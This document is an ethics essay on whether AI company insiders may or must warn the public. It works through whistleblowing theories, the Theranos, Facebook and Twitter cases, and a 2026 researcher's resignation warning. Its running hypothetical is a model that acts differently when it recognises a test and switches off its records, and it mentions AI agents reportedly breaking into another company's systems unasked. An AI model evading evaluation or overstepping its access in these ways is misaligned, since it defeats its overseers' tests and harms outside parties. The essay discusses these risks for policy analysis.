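The evaluator easily meets the first two conditions. Whether she meets the third depends on what the company tells its customers. If it announces that the model passed its safety tests and omits her result, it misleads people about a serious risk, and her tests help make the announcement believable. If it publishes her result along with its reasons for doubting it, the release may be unwise without being a serious wrong. Under Davis's conditions, she then has no duty to speak, although the model is just as dangerous.

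Unlike De George, Davis doesn't require her to convince an impartial observer or expect to succeed. But Davis adds a requirement that she find wrongdoing, which is hard to establish when a release is lawful and competent people disagree about the risk. The sixth condition is also hard to apply when she is deciding what to do, because she can have excellent grounds for a belief that later turns out to be false.

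Davis's theory also covers only people who are still inside the organisation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Many find this counterintuitive, because it excludes Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and Edward Snowden, who exposed surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Under the theory, the evaluator could escape her duty by resigning quietly the day before release, even though the company would go on using her tests to reassure customers.

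### Ceva and Bocchiola on the duties of a role

De George and Davis treat whistleblowing as an act of individual dissent. The political philosophers Ceva and Bocchiola argue in their book *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2019) that such acts can be praiseworthy but are not duties. They hold that whistleblowing is a duty when it is part of how an organisation keeps itself accountable.

Jing argues in *Speaking Truth to Power?* that an organisation consists of connected roles, and each person can do their job properly only if the others do theirs. One person's wrongdoing therefore threatens the whole organisation, and its other members have a duty to help correct it. On this view, reporting is an ordinary part of everyone's job, as it already is for an internal investigator.

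The evaluator's job is to find out what the model does and report it. If her managers leave her result out of the safety report, they defeat the purpose of her work, and she has a duty to raise this with the people they answer to, such as the safety committee and the board. She doesn't need proof that doing so will prevent harm. She also shouldn't need unusual courage, because a well-run company would have a routine way to do it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a partial example from Microsoft, whose employees can report concerns about its safety framework through existing channels, with the option of anonymity and protection from retaliation.

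Jing objects that this theory is too idealistic because it relies on organisations that are already transparent and work well. The objection applies strongly to an AI company whose board and safety committee hold shares that a delay could devalue. If they ignore an insider's concerns, the theory offers less guidance on whether she owes the public a warning. Ceva and Bocchiola's examples include Snowden and Chelsea Manning, who disclosed government secrets, but a private company answers to the public much less directly than a government does.

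In *Theories of whistleblowing*, a survey of the debate, Ceva and Bocchiola (2019) suggest combining their kind of theory with the kind that treats disclosure as a last resort. The evaluator could do this by treating internal reports as part of her job and a public warning as an exceptional step.

Professional codes go further toward a duty to the public. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE 2014) holds that engineers sometimes have a duty, not just a right, to speak out about a public danger. Under the Association for Computing Machinery's code, which Hunt (2024) discusses in *Whistleblowing in Software Engineering*, computing professionals may need to blow the whistle if leaders do not reduce a risk. But AI researchers need no licence, so they can ignore the code without losing the right to work.

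The theories give these verdicts on the evaluator's case:

| Theory | May she warn the public before release? | Must she? |
|---|---|---|
| Bok | Yes, if internal routes fail and she accuses nobody unfairly | No fixed rule; she must weigh the public good against the breach of loyalty |
| De George, strict wording | No | No |
| De George, looser wording | Yes, once she has tried the board | Only if her evidence is convincing and she has a reasonable chance of preventing the harm |
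| Davis | Yes, if the company is seriously misleading people | Yes, on the same condition, if her work contributes |
| Ceva and Bocchiola | Yes, as a last resort | She must report inside the company; warning the public is praiseworthy |

### Danger that is probable rather than proven

On the night before Challenger's launch, the engineers at Morton Thiokol thought there was enough uncertainty to postpone it. NASA asked for evidence that launching was unsafe. Philosophy News notes that this shifted the burden of proof, because the original question was whether it was safe to fly. The evaluator's managers do the same if they insist that she prove the model deceptive before they will delay.

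But the company can't prove that the model is perfectly safe either. TU Delft's *The Challenger Launch Decision* makes this point about spaceflight, and adds that the disaster alone doesn't prove the decision to launch was wrong. Reasonable and reckless decisions can both turn out well or badly, so it would be a mistake to judge the evaluator's warning only by whether the model later hurts anyone.

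A rough calculation shows how a warning can be worthwhile even if it will probably prevent nothing. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the model hides its behaviour, a 10% chance that it then seriously injures 1,000 people, and a 25% chance that a public warning would prevent this. The warning then has a

0.30 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.0075

chance of preventing the disaster, or less than 1%. But on average it spares 7.5 people a serious injury. That could easily justify a month's delay, although the evaluator is nowhere near meeting De George's fifth condition in its strict form.

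The 10% figure is the weak point, because the evaluator has test results that bear on whether the model hides its behaviour but almost none on how often this would lead to disaster. If the true figure were 0.1%, the warning would spare an average of 0.075 people, and the harm from a delay might matter more. A frightened employee could also justify nearly any disclosure by imagining a large enough catastrophe.

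This is a good reason to keep the fourth condition and apply it to the risk rather than the outcome. An impartial observer may not know whether the model will injure anyone, yet still agree that the risk is too high to accept without another month of tests. The evaluator should also consider which mistake would be easier to undo. A company can still release a model after a month's delay, but it can't recall the model's weights once it has published them for anyone to download.

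### Evidence that could help attackers

The best evidence for the evaluator's warning includes the exact tasks that made the model switch off its records. Publishing them would let other researchers check her result, but it would also show people who want to misuse the model how to get it to act without leaving a trace. And because developers train later models on text from the internet, a published description of the tests might help those models recognise them.

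De George's fourth condition requires only that she *have* evidence that would convince an impartial observer, so she doesn't need to publish all this. She could publicly say that the model behaved differently when a task looked like a test, call for an outside check, and give the tasks to a regulator or an independent laboratory. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a similar policy from Microsoft, which promises to share information about a model's capabilities, evaluations and risk classification while limiting details that could create security risks.

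A company can also use this kind of caution as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. Bellaby (2018), in *The ethics of whistleblowing*, describes the same problem in intelligence agencies, which need some secrecy but have used it excessively to conceal serious abuses. Sharing the secrets with overseers doesn't fully solve the problem, because the public can't observe the overseers either. A laboratory that checks the evaluator's result should therefore be free to publish its conclusion, even if it keeps the tasks secret. If the company pays the laboratory and can veto publication, the public has little reason to trust its review.

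How much an insider may reveal depends on the danger. The researcher whose model helped her to make a biological weapon would find it very hard to justify publishing her requests to the model, because others could use them to cause the same harm. She could still say that the model had failed a serious biological test. The evaluator may reveal more, because a general description of her experiment wouldn't help an attacker much.

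### When other companies would do the same

Suppose a rival plans to release a similar model six weeks later, after weaker tests. Even if the evaluator's warning stops her company, it may only postpone the harm. Her case then fails De George's fifth condition, so she has no duty to speak, though she may still be permitted to. On Davis's theory, the rival makes no difference, because her work would still contribute to her company's wrong. Ceva and Bocchiola's account also leaves her duty to report inside the company unchanged.

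De George's result is uncomfortable when evaluators at five companies each find the same fault. Each can truthfully say that her silence changes little because the other four companies will release their systems anyway. So all five stay quiet, even though five warnings together might have persuaded a government to act. The fifth condition works better if the evaluator considers what her warning might contribute to a joint effort, as well as whether it would prevent the harm by itself.

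A warning can also do more than stop one release. If this model can recognise tests, others may too, and rivals and regulators could look for the same fault. A regulator may also be able to restrain all the companies at once, which matters because if employees speak out only at the more careful companies, those companies are delayed while the careless ones gain customers.

An insider who warns about the race between AI companies may not need to reveal any secrets, as Coxon's warning showed. De George's requirement to exhaust internal channels makes much less sense for such a warning, since no single company's board can end the race. An insider who breaks no confidence has less to justify, though she still owes her audience an accurate account of the danger.

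### Does the whistleblower's motive matter?

People often judge whistleblowers by their motives. ASCE describes a popular view of them as either heroes of great moral courage or disgruntled former employees and glory-seekers. In *The Sound of Silence* (2019), the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada lists perceived motive (personal gain or the benefit of others) among the main criteria people use to distinguish appropriate whistleblowing from exaggeration.

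Neither De George's conditions nor Davis's mention motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comes closer, listing an intention to solve the problem among the typical elements of whistleblowing. But someone can intend to stop a release because they care about the people it would harm or because they will make money when it stops.

Suppose the company is listed on a stock exchange and two evaluators, Anna and Ben, have the same records. Both have gone to the board without success. Each is ready to publish the same accurate statement on the same day, and it would meet all five of De George's conditions. Anna wants to protect the public, while Ben has bet against the company's shares and cares only about his profit.

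Customers need the warning just as much if it comes from Ben. If Anna falls ill and only Ben can publish the warning, he should publish it, because his silence would leave people in danger merely to stop him from profiting. His disclosure is right, but he deserves little praise. He may also have done a separate wrong by trading on confidential information, which could be a crime. Sanders (2013), in *The Responsibility to Lie and the Obligation to Report (Digest Summary)*, similarly describes whistleblowing as an act that can be admirable even when the whistleblowers are morally ambiguous.

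When the company ignored a serious danger, it plausibly lost its right to demand secrecy from Ben as well as Anna, in which case Ben may break his promise of confidentiality even though he doesn't care about the public. Someone might object that insiders may break such a promise only *in order to* protect the public. This is less plausible, because it makes the customers' protection depend on Ben's state of mind.

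Motive matters when it changes what Ben does. He might delay the warning for a week while he builds up his bet, or leave out his managers' innocent explanation to make the share price fall further. He might also choose a newspaper over a regulator that could have fixed the problem quietly. These choices make the disclosure itself worse, and critics can object to them without guessing at his motives. Anna might make some of the same choices out of anger or a wish for attention, and they would be just as wrong.

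### Keeping the job and the shares

Suppose the evaluator writes to the board, the board approves the release, and she decides not to go public. She stays at the company and keeps her shares. Whether this makes her complicit depends on her work there. If the company uses her tests to tell customers that the model is safe, and she believes the tests don't show that, she contributes to the deception in Davis's sense. If she moves to a team that fixes the problem, her work no longer contributes in the same way.

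Her position also matters. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* argues that people in a hierarchy differ in their power to resist wrongdoing, and therefore in their responsibility for it. The head of research, who can delay the release, is more responsible than the evaluator, who is in turn more responsible than a payroll clerk who has never seen the results. Objecting also lessens a person's responsibility somewhat. The evaluator put her concern in writing, while a colleague who understood the results and said nothing made it easier for the managers to believe that everyone agreed.

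Owning shares involves the evaluator less in any wrong than doing the work does. Her existing shares don't help the company release the model, so keeping them contributes very little. But they let her profit from the release, and they give her a financial motive to believe the model is safe. Selling them might remove that motive, but it wouldn't excuse her if she kept producing misleading test results.

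The best argument for staying is that she can do more good inside the company. If she resigns, the company may replace her with someone less careful. She would lose the chance to find a worse fault in the next model, along with any trust she has built with the people who decide on releases. If conscientious employees all leave, the company will still build its models, with fewer people to object.

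This argument is sometimes correct, but employees can have a financial reason to believe it. An employee whose shares vest at $20,000 a month, like the researcher in the first case after her cliff, earns another $240,000 for each year that she acts on it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees may censor themselves, and describes this risk as especially important if a release or a rise in the company's value rewards them all. The evaluator might therefore overestimate her influence without noticing, and her colleagues, who are paid the same way, are unlikely to correct her.

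Bias doesn't prove that she is wrong to stay. People who leave can be biased too, for example by the admiration a public resignation brings or by a job offer from a rival. To check her reasoning, she could write down, before her next shares vest, what influence she expects to have over the coming year and what would make her leave, and give this to a friend who owns no shares in the company. If after a year she can't name one decision she changed, her influence is no longer much of a reason to stay.

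## What happened to earlier whistleblowers in technology companies?

An insider deciding whether to warn the public has to guess what the warning will achieve and what she will lose by giving it. Five well-known cases at Theranos, Twitter and Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) give her some evidence. The whistleblowers had very different sums at stake and took their concerns to different people, but all mainly described things that had already happened.

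### Theranos: Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung

Theranos, a private company, claimed it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. In 2014 its investors valued it at about $9 billion. Shultz and Cheung, both recent graduates, worked in its laboratories for less than a year and left in April 2014. They had seen the company's testing device fail quality checks. John Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* (2018) describes an experiment in which the device tested 247 blood samples, 66 of them known to be positive for syphilis. It detected 65% of the positive samples on the first run and 80% on the second, but Theranos's validation report gave the rate as 95%.

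Shultz complained to New York State's laboratory regulators under a false name, then emailed the founder, Elizabeth Holmes. Her deputy, Sunny Balwani, replied angrily, and Shultz resigned. He couldn't persuade his grandfather George Shultz, a former US Secretary of State who sat on the company's board. In 2015 the younger Shultz and Cheung became confidential sources for Carreyrou, then a reporter at The Wall Street Journal. In September 2015 Cheung also wrote to the federal agency that oversees laboratories, and its inspectors arrived that month.

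The inspectors could compare her claims with the laboratory's records. In 2016 the agency revoked the laboratory's certificate, and Theranos closed two years later. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients, although the patients were the ones in physical danger. A separate jury convicted Balwani of defrauding both groups.

### Facebook: Sophie Zhang and Frances Haugen

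Zhang was a data scientist who looked for fake activity on Facebook. In 2018 she found that someone who managed the Honduran president's page was also running hundreds of fake pages to make his posts look popular. She pressed managers and vice-presidents to act, but Facebook took almost a year to remove the network. A similar operation by Azerbaijan's ruling party lasted more than a year after she reported it.

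Facebook fired her in September 2020 and offered her $64,000 in severance if she signed a non-disparagement agreement. She refused, as Daniel Kokotajlo later did at OpenAI with far more money at risk. When she left, she posted a long memo for her colleagues, which BuzzFeed News obtained within weeks. In April 2021 she told her story in the Guardian, with documents. Facebook had removed both networks by then, but no fine was publicly announced afterward.

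Haugen was a product manager on a Facebook team that worked on election interference and misinformation. She was in touch with a Wall Street Journal reporter from December 2020 and photographed thousands of pages of internal research before she left in May 2021. In September, the newspaper began its series and her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC. She also gave the documents to Congress, revealed her name on television on 3 October and testified to the Senate two days later.

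Haugen's complaints to the SEC alleged that Facebook had misled investors by hiding what its own research showed. The SEC doesn't police harm to teenagers, but it can act when a company misleads investors about that harm. Making the complaints about investors also gave Haugen some legal protection for what she told the agency, though not for everything she gave a newspaper.

Her documents proved what Facebook's researchers had told the company, but not that the researchers were right. One slide stated that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already said they had such issues, and that it relied on self-reports. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but it doesn't explain why the company kept the finding to itself.

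Haugen may well have strengthened the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act as they went through parliament, but AIWI is probably too generous in crediting her testimony with directly shaping them. The European Commission had proposed its law in December 2020 and the British government had published a draft bill in May 2021, both months before the first article based on her disclosures.

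### Twitter: Peiter Zatko

Zatko, a famous hacker known as Mudge, became Twitter's head of security in late 2020. He concluded that about half the staff had access to the live system and its user data, and that many servers ran outdated software. He raised this with executives and, in early 2022, accused them of misleading the board about security. Twitter fired him that January.

In June 2022 Twitter agreed to pay Peiter Zatko, its former head of security, about $7 million to settle a dispute over lost pay, according to The Wall Street Journal. The settlement restricted what he could say in public but allowed him to testify to Congress and file whistleblower complaints with the government. On 6 July he sent a complaint to the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, alleging that Twitter had deceived its regulators and investors.

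Two days later Elon Musk announced that he was abandoning his $44 billion purchase of Twitter, and on 12 July the company sued to make him complete it. CNN and The Washington Post published Zatko's complaint on 23 August, eight weeks before the trial date. The complaint included allegations about fake accounts, already Musk's main excuse for withdrawing, and his lawyers quickly added Zatko's claims to their case.

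The timing made people wonder whether Zatko was helping Musk. His lawyers said he had begun preparing the disclosure in March, before Musk's interest in Twitter became public, and had not been in contact with Musk about it. The settlement is weak evidence that Zatko had a motive to accuse Twitter, because he had already secured the money. He could also have received a whistleblower award, but that was uncertain. Musk cited the payment to Zatko as another reason to cancel the deal, arguing that Twitter had needed his consent to make it.

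Zatko's disclosure led to a Senate hearing and gave Musk an argument for backing out of his deal to buy Twitter, but Musk completed the purchase in October 2022 at the original price.

### Meta: Sarah Wynn-Williams

Wynn-Williams was a director of global public policy at Facebook until the company fired her in August 2017. In her complaint in *Sarah Wynn-Williams v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), she alleges that Facebook was ready to give the Chinese government access to users' data in return for entry to the Chinese market, and that it aimed beauty adverts at teenage girls when they felt worthless. She also accuses her manager of sexual harassment. Meta says that an investigation at the time found her allegations misleading and unfounded.

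She lost 13,167 unvested shares when Facebook fired her. They were worth about $2.2 million at the time, at roughly $170 a share, and her lawyers value them at about $8 million at the 2026 share price. According to the complaint, she had stayed despite her misgivings partly because her shares, her family's health insurance and her immigration status depended on the job.

Two weeks after her dismissal, Wynn-Williams signed a severance contract with a non-disparagement clause. It also required both sides to take disputes to arbitration, where an arbitrator decides in private instead of a judge. *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that Meta's lawyers told a court she had accepted a $780,000 payout. Wynn-Williams says she signed under duress, because Facebook would otherwise have withheld her health cover and the chance to reclaim more than $300,000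 in business expenses.

Sarah Wynn-Williams sent the SEC a 78-page report in April 2024 and complained to the Justice Department in March 2025. Her memoir, *Careless People*, came out on 11 March 2025. The next day an emergency arbitrator, who had heard only from Meta, ordered her to stop promoting the book and stop criticising the company, whether or not she believed what she said was true. The arbitrator had no power over her publisher, which had not signed her contract with Meta, and the book became a bestseller.

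Engadget's *Meta is trying to stop a former employee from promoting her book* reports that Meta's spokesman claimed the ruling "affirms" that a "false and defamatory" book should never have been published. The publisher replied that the order didn't mention the book's claims. The publisher was right, since a non-disparagement clause forbids true criticism as well as false.

The order kept the severance contract's exceptions, and in April 2025 Wynn-Williams testified to the Senate. But a few days earlier, the arbitrator had suggested that she was not allowed to talk informally with legislators, because they might repeat her statements in public. Meta is seeking $50,000 for each breach of the contract, so sixteen breaches would cost her more than the payout.

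In May 2026 she sat silently on a panel at the Hay Festival, a British literary event, partly from fear of sanctions and partly in protest. Meta asked the arbitrator to penalise her for this too, arguing that the other panellists were critics of the company. Meta told TechRadar that it was entitled to ask her to observe the order, according to *She sat in silence as others discussed her "hostage situation"*.

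She sued Meta in June 2026 to have the order set aside. On 4 September a federal judge in California ruled that she had waived her challenge by taking part in the arbitration for more than a year (Atkins 2026, *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight*). The dispute stayed in arbitration, with a full hearing due in October. In late November she published an essay about living under the order, saying she was scared and might end up bankrupt (quoted in Wilkins 2026, *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*).

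Zhang gave up $64,000 and could speak to any journalist. Wynn-Williams, who had two young children to insure, accepted much more money and has been unable to discuss her own book for over a year.

### How the companies attacked them

| Whistleblower | Lost or gave up | Gained or could gain | The company's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shultz and Cheung | Their jobs; over $400,000 in legal fees for Shultz's family | No known payment for the disclosure | "Inexperienced and disgruntled" former employees |
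| Zhang | Her job and $64,000 in severance | No known payment for the disclosure | A poor performer who was wrong about Facebook's priorities |
| Haugen | A well-paid job, which she left | A possible SEC award; later a book | Too junior to know what executives had decided |
| Zatko | His job | About $7 million, before he reported; a possible SEC award | A failed executive with "opportunistic timing" |
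| Wynn-Williams | Her job and 13,167 unvested shares | $780,000 on leaving; income from her book | Dismissed for poor performance and "toxic behavior" |

The companies mostly attacked the whistleblowers' competence and character rather than accusing them of greed. Attacking competence helps a company because someone who is bad at her job may also have misunderstood what she saw. But an employee can get a poor performance rating because she raised concerns. Zhang's managers wanted her to spend less time on political manipulation, the problem she was reporting. Wynn-Williams got her lowest rating from the manager she accuses of harassment.

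Evidence about the events themselves is much more informative than evidence about the whistleblower. Theranos could call Shultz inexperienced, but that didn't change the results of its syphilis test. Engadget noted that many former employees had publicly disputed Wynn-Williams's account of what happened at Facebook. Their testimony bears more directly on whether she is right than her performance review does, although some of them may have interests of their own.

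Haugen told The New York Times that she had made money in cryptocurrency and could support herself. Politico reported that philanthropic groups backed by Pierre Omidyar, the eBay founder and a critic of large technology companies, were helping with her publicity and had funded the nonprofit that represented her. Readers might reasonably want to know this when judging her proposals for regulation, but it has little bearing on whether the documents were genuine, which Facebook didn't deny.

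### Documented facts and forecasts

An AI researcher who has records of a dangerous test result is in much the same position as Shultz. An inspector could examine the records, repeat the test and compare the result with what the company told its customers. Jacob Coxon's warning that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade is a prediction that an inspector can't yet check, so Coxon could be right and still have nothing to show a regulator.

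Forecasts are also hard to present as deception of investors, which is what Haugen and Zatko alleged to the SEC, because deception requires a false or misleading statement. Theranos, for example, told investors that its technology worked when it didn't. An AI company that openly warns that its technology could cause a catastrophe has already told investors about the general danger, so an employee who agrees with the warning has no deception to report. She could report deception if the company had announced that a model passed safety tests it had failed.

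Courts still hear claims of that narrower kind. In November 2026 a federal judge let WhatsApp's former cybersecurity chief pursue a retaliation claim against Meta, as Eslinger reported in *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit* (2026). The former chief says he reported Meta for misleading investors about its privacy programme. In August 2026 Arturo Béjar, another former Meta employee, was a key witness for a group of US states that accuse the company of lying to the public about its risks to children, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026).

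Many AI warnings contain both factual claims and forecasts. AIWI lists anonymous reports from April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. Test logs and release dates could show whether this happened, but not whether the shorter tests had missed anything dangerous, let alone how likely a disaster was. A warning is easier to judge if the insider separates the factual claims from the forecast, so that a reader who doubts the forecast can still accept that the company cut its testing.

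The facts that whistleblowers reported at Theranos clearly showed a danger, since a patient with a false test result could get the wrong treatment. The danger was less clear at Facebook, where people still argue about how much harm Instagram causes. With an unreleased AI system, whether the facts show a danger may depend on several disputed assumptions about what the system could do and how people would use it.

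Insiders can still share forecasts. Roger Boisjoly's warning about the space shuttle's seals was a forecast, and damage to seals on earlier flights supported it. But a forecaster can't expect a document to settle the argument, and has to explain why present evidence points to future harm.

### The cases nobody hears about

Famous whistleblowing cases overstate how often disclosures lead to change, because journalists and researchers are more likely to notice a disclosure that had an effect. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases related to AI safety and published 22, six of them about named people. All six led to some change at the company, but an insider's own chance of success is much lower.

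Suppose 200 employees report equally serious problems and 20 of them get their company to change something. If the press covers 80% of the successes but only 5% of the failures, the public hears about 16 successes and 9 failures, so the success rate looks like 64% when it is really 10%.

The same selection makes whistleblowers look more reliable than they are. Shultz became famous because he was right. An employee who misread a spreadsheet and wrongly accused a company of faking its tests would probably never have a book written about her. Theranos therefore shows that a junior employee can be right when a celebrated founder and a distinguished board are wrong, but not how often this happens.

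Public cases make internal reporting look less effective than it is. AIWI found that all six named people tried internal channels before going outside the company. If a manager had fixed the problem promptly, there would have been no public case to include, so an insider can't infer from these cases that her own manager will ignore her.

Even famous whistleblowers may not achieve much. Of the five cases here, only Theranos ended with the company closed and its leaders in prison. Anonymous cases may also differ from the famous ones. AIWI counted sixteen cases in about a year in which insiders spoke anonymously through journalists, mostly about OpenAI and xAI. These insiders avoided some of the personal consequences, but readers couldn't check what each of them had seen or what shares they owned.

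## How far should a warning from an interested speaker be believed?

A reader who can't inspect an AI company's models has to judge a warning partly by the person who gives it. If that person makes money when people believe the warning, they might give it whether or not it is true. Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 did not seem open to this suspicion, because he left Anthropic two months before his first shares would have vested. Giving up those shares is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but much weaker evidence that he is right about AI.

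### What Coxon claimed

Coxon, then 27, announced his resignation in seven posts on X on 8 September. He researched the early training of models, not safety. His best-known claim was that the people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private.

Coxon also tried to explain why people who believe this keep building AI. In the posts that CTech quoted, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood them but expected nobody else to act responsibly and so wanted to get there first. He thought no private company should take that gamble on everyone's behalf. According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which printed the thread in Turkish, he was hopeful that US companies could agree to control the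 pace of development. He thought this had become more feasible because of incidents like the one in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, although nobody had asked them to.

Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake. He told Mills that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight, although he hadn't seen this happen at Anthropic. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people at Anthropic justify pressing ahead. His warning therefore consisted of testimony about his colleagues' beliefs and a prediction about where the race would lead, and he didn't accuse anyone of breaking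 a rule.

He said he spent four months at Anthropic. In other accounts, which the blogger paddo (2026) mentions in *I Agree With Jacob*, he joined only in July or stayed just six weeks. The shorter his stay, the less he could have seen of how Anthropic makes decisions.

It is hard to say what he lost by giving the warning. He lost the Anthropic shares by resigning, and would have lost them even if he had left quietly. By posting the thread, he endangered his chances of another job at a frontier AI company, though he said he was leaving the industry anyway. He also risked lowering the value of his OpenAI shares, since a slowdown could hurt OpenAI as much as Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was planning to list its shares at a valuation of more than $1 trillion, so even a small stake might be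 worth a great deal.

### How colleagues and critics replied

Within a day, people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, another research lead, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

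These colleagues are well placed to confirm what people at Anthropic believe, so their replies strongly support that part of the thread. The replies support the forecast less strongly, partly because Coxon wrote about the end of this decade, while Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten years. The three also work at the same company, where they see much of the same evidence and hear the same arguments.

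Mint's *'World has to work together...'* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Amodei presented the resignation as a criticism of the whole industry by someone who thought Anthropic was its most responsible company. That is a generous reading, since Coxon wrote in the thread that neither company was acting responsibly.

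Some critics suspected a sales pitch despite Coxon's denial, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Its journalists called the warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought it reckless to dismiss people who see unreleased models. Other sceptics noticed that The Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and that three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. The timing suggests planning, but people with sincere messages also talk to journalists in advance, so it is weak evidence about whether he believed what he wrote.

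Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon never explained what the public should do about the danger. Coxon did suggest a temporary ban on improving models and urged other researchers to demand different conditions, but he offered ordinary readers very little. The complaint is about the warning's usefulness, and a warning can be true even if nobody knows what to do about it.

### Statements against interest

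American courts have long had to decide when to trust people they can't question. They usually exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for a "statement against interest". The speaker must be unavailable to testify, and the statement must have been so contrary to their own financial, property or legal interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. In a criminal case, a statement that exposes the speaker to criminal liability also needs corroborating circumstances that clearly indicate it is trustworthy.

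Judges apply the hearsay exception for statements against interest to each part of a statement separately. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), police found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a man's car, and he told them it belonged to Williamson. The Supreme Court held that the exception covers only the remarks that incriminate the speaker. The driver's admission that he knew about the cocaine hurt him, but he might have hoped to get a lighter sentence by blaming a bigger dealer.

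Readers can divide a warning about AI in the same way. Hubinger's admission that his employer had no plan for aligning superintelligence was probably against his financial interest, assuming he owns Anthropic shares. Anthropic was reportedly preparing to list its shares as early as mid-October, and the remark could have worried investors. His estimate of the chance of extinction is less clearly against his interest, because it also implies that AI will soon be immensely powerful and makes his team's work look more important.

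### Why giving up shares can be informative

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how a sacrifice can reveal something an audience can't observe. In one of his examples, less productive workers are worth a wage of 1 to an employer and more productive workers a wage of 2, but employers can't tell them apart. Education teaches nothing useful here. A year of it costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker only 0.5, because she finds studying easier.

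Suppose employers pay the higher wage only to people with 1.5 years of education. A less productive worker would spend 1.5 to earn an extra 1, so he doesn't get the education. A more productive worker spends 0.75 to earn the same extra 1, so she gets it. Employers can tell them apart, even though the education was useless. This works for any requirement between one and two years. The signal identifies the productive workers only because it costs them less than it costs everyone else.

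Leaving unvested shares behind can work the same way. A researcher who expects her company to flourish loses the full value of her grant when she resigns. One who thinks there is an even chance of catastrophe before she could spend the money loses about half as much, and she can stop doing work she thinks is wrong. Resigning is therefore easier for people who are truly worried, so it is some evidence of their beliefs.

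But leaving before collecting shares may also be easy for people with other reasons to go. A rival might have offered to replace the lost shares, or the researcher might already be rich or expect to be dismissed. Coxon said he planned to leave the industry, so a rival's offer is an unlikely explanation. Daniel Kokotajlo gave a clearer signal in 2024, when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit contract. He believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth specifically so that he could criticise the company. Coxon could have worked at Anthropic for two more months, collected his first shares and still criticised the company.

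### The July letter

Six weeks before he resigned, Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published on 28 July 2026. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These tools would make it possible to slow down later; the letter did not call for an immediate slowdown. The signers argued that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They also argued that no company or country could easily slow down alone, because its competitors would carry on.

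By early August, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies had signed, according to Willison (2026). They included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The newsletter thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, gave a breakdown by company from the first evening, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signers | Staff | Share who signed |
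|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Most signers presumably kept their shares, and they probably gave up little by signing. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees of either company who signed were therefore agreeing with their employer. Even so, a first-day copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 267 anonymous entries out of 1,134. Some of these signers may have feared consequences, though others may just have wanted privacy.

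It is also unclear whether the letter went against the signers' financial interests, since rules for everyone might protect the firms already in the lead.

The letter's broad wording attracted people with very different views. One signer at Anthropic wrote that the present pace wasn't yet dangerous, while Swante Scholz, who works at Google, worried that the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, complained that the letter played down the danger. The letter opened by saying that a good outcome "is not guaranteed", and Soares thought no engineer would describe a bridge that way if experts feared it might collapse. Soares has a point that a signature reveals little. Scholz's comment is better evidence of alarm than a signature alone because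 it directly criticises an employer.

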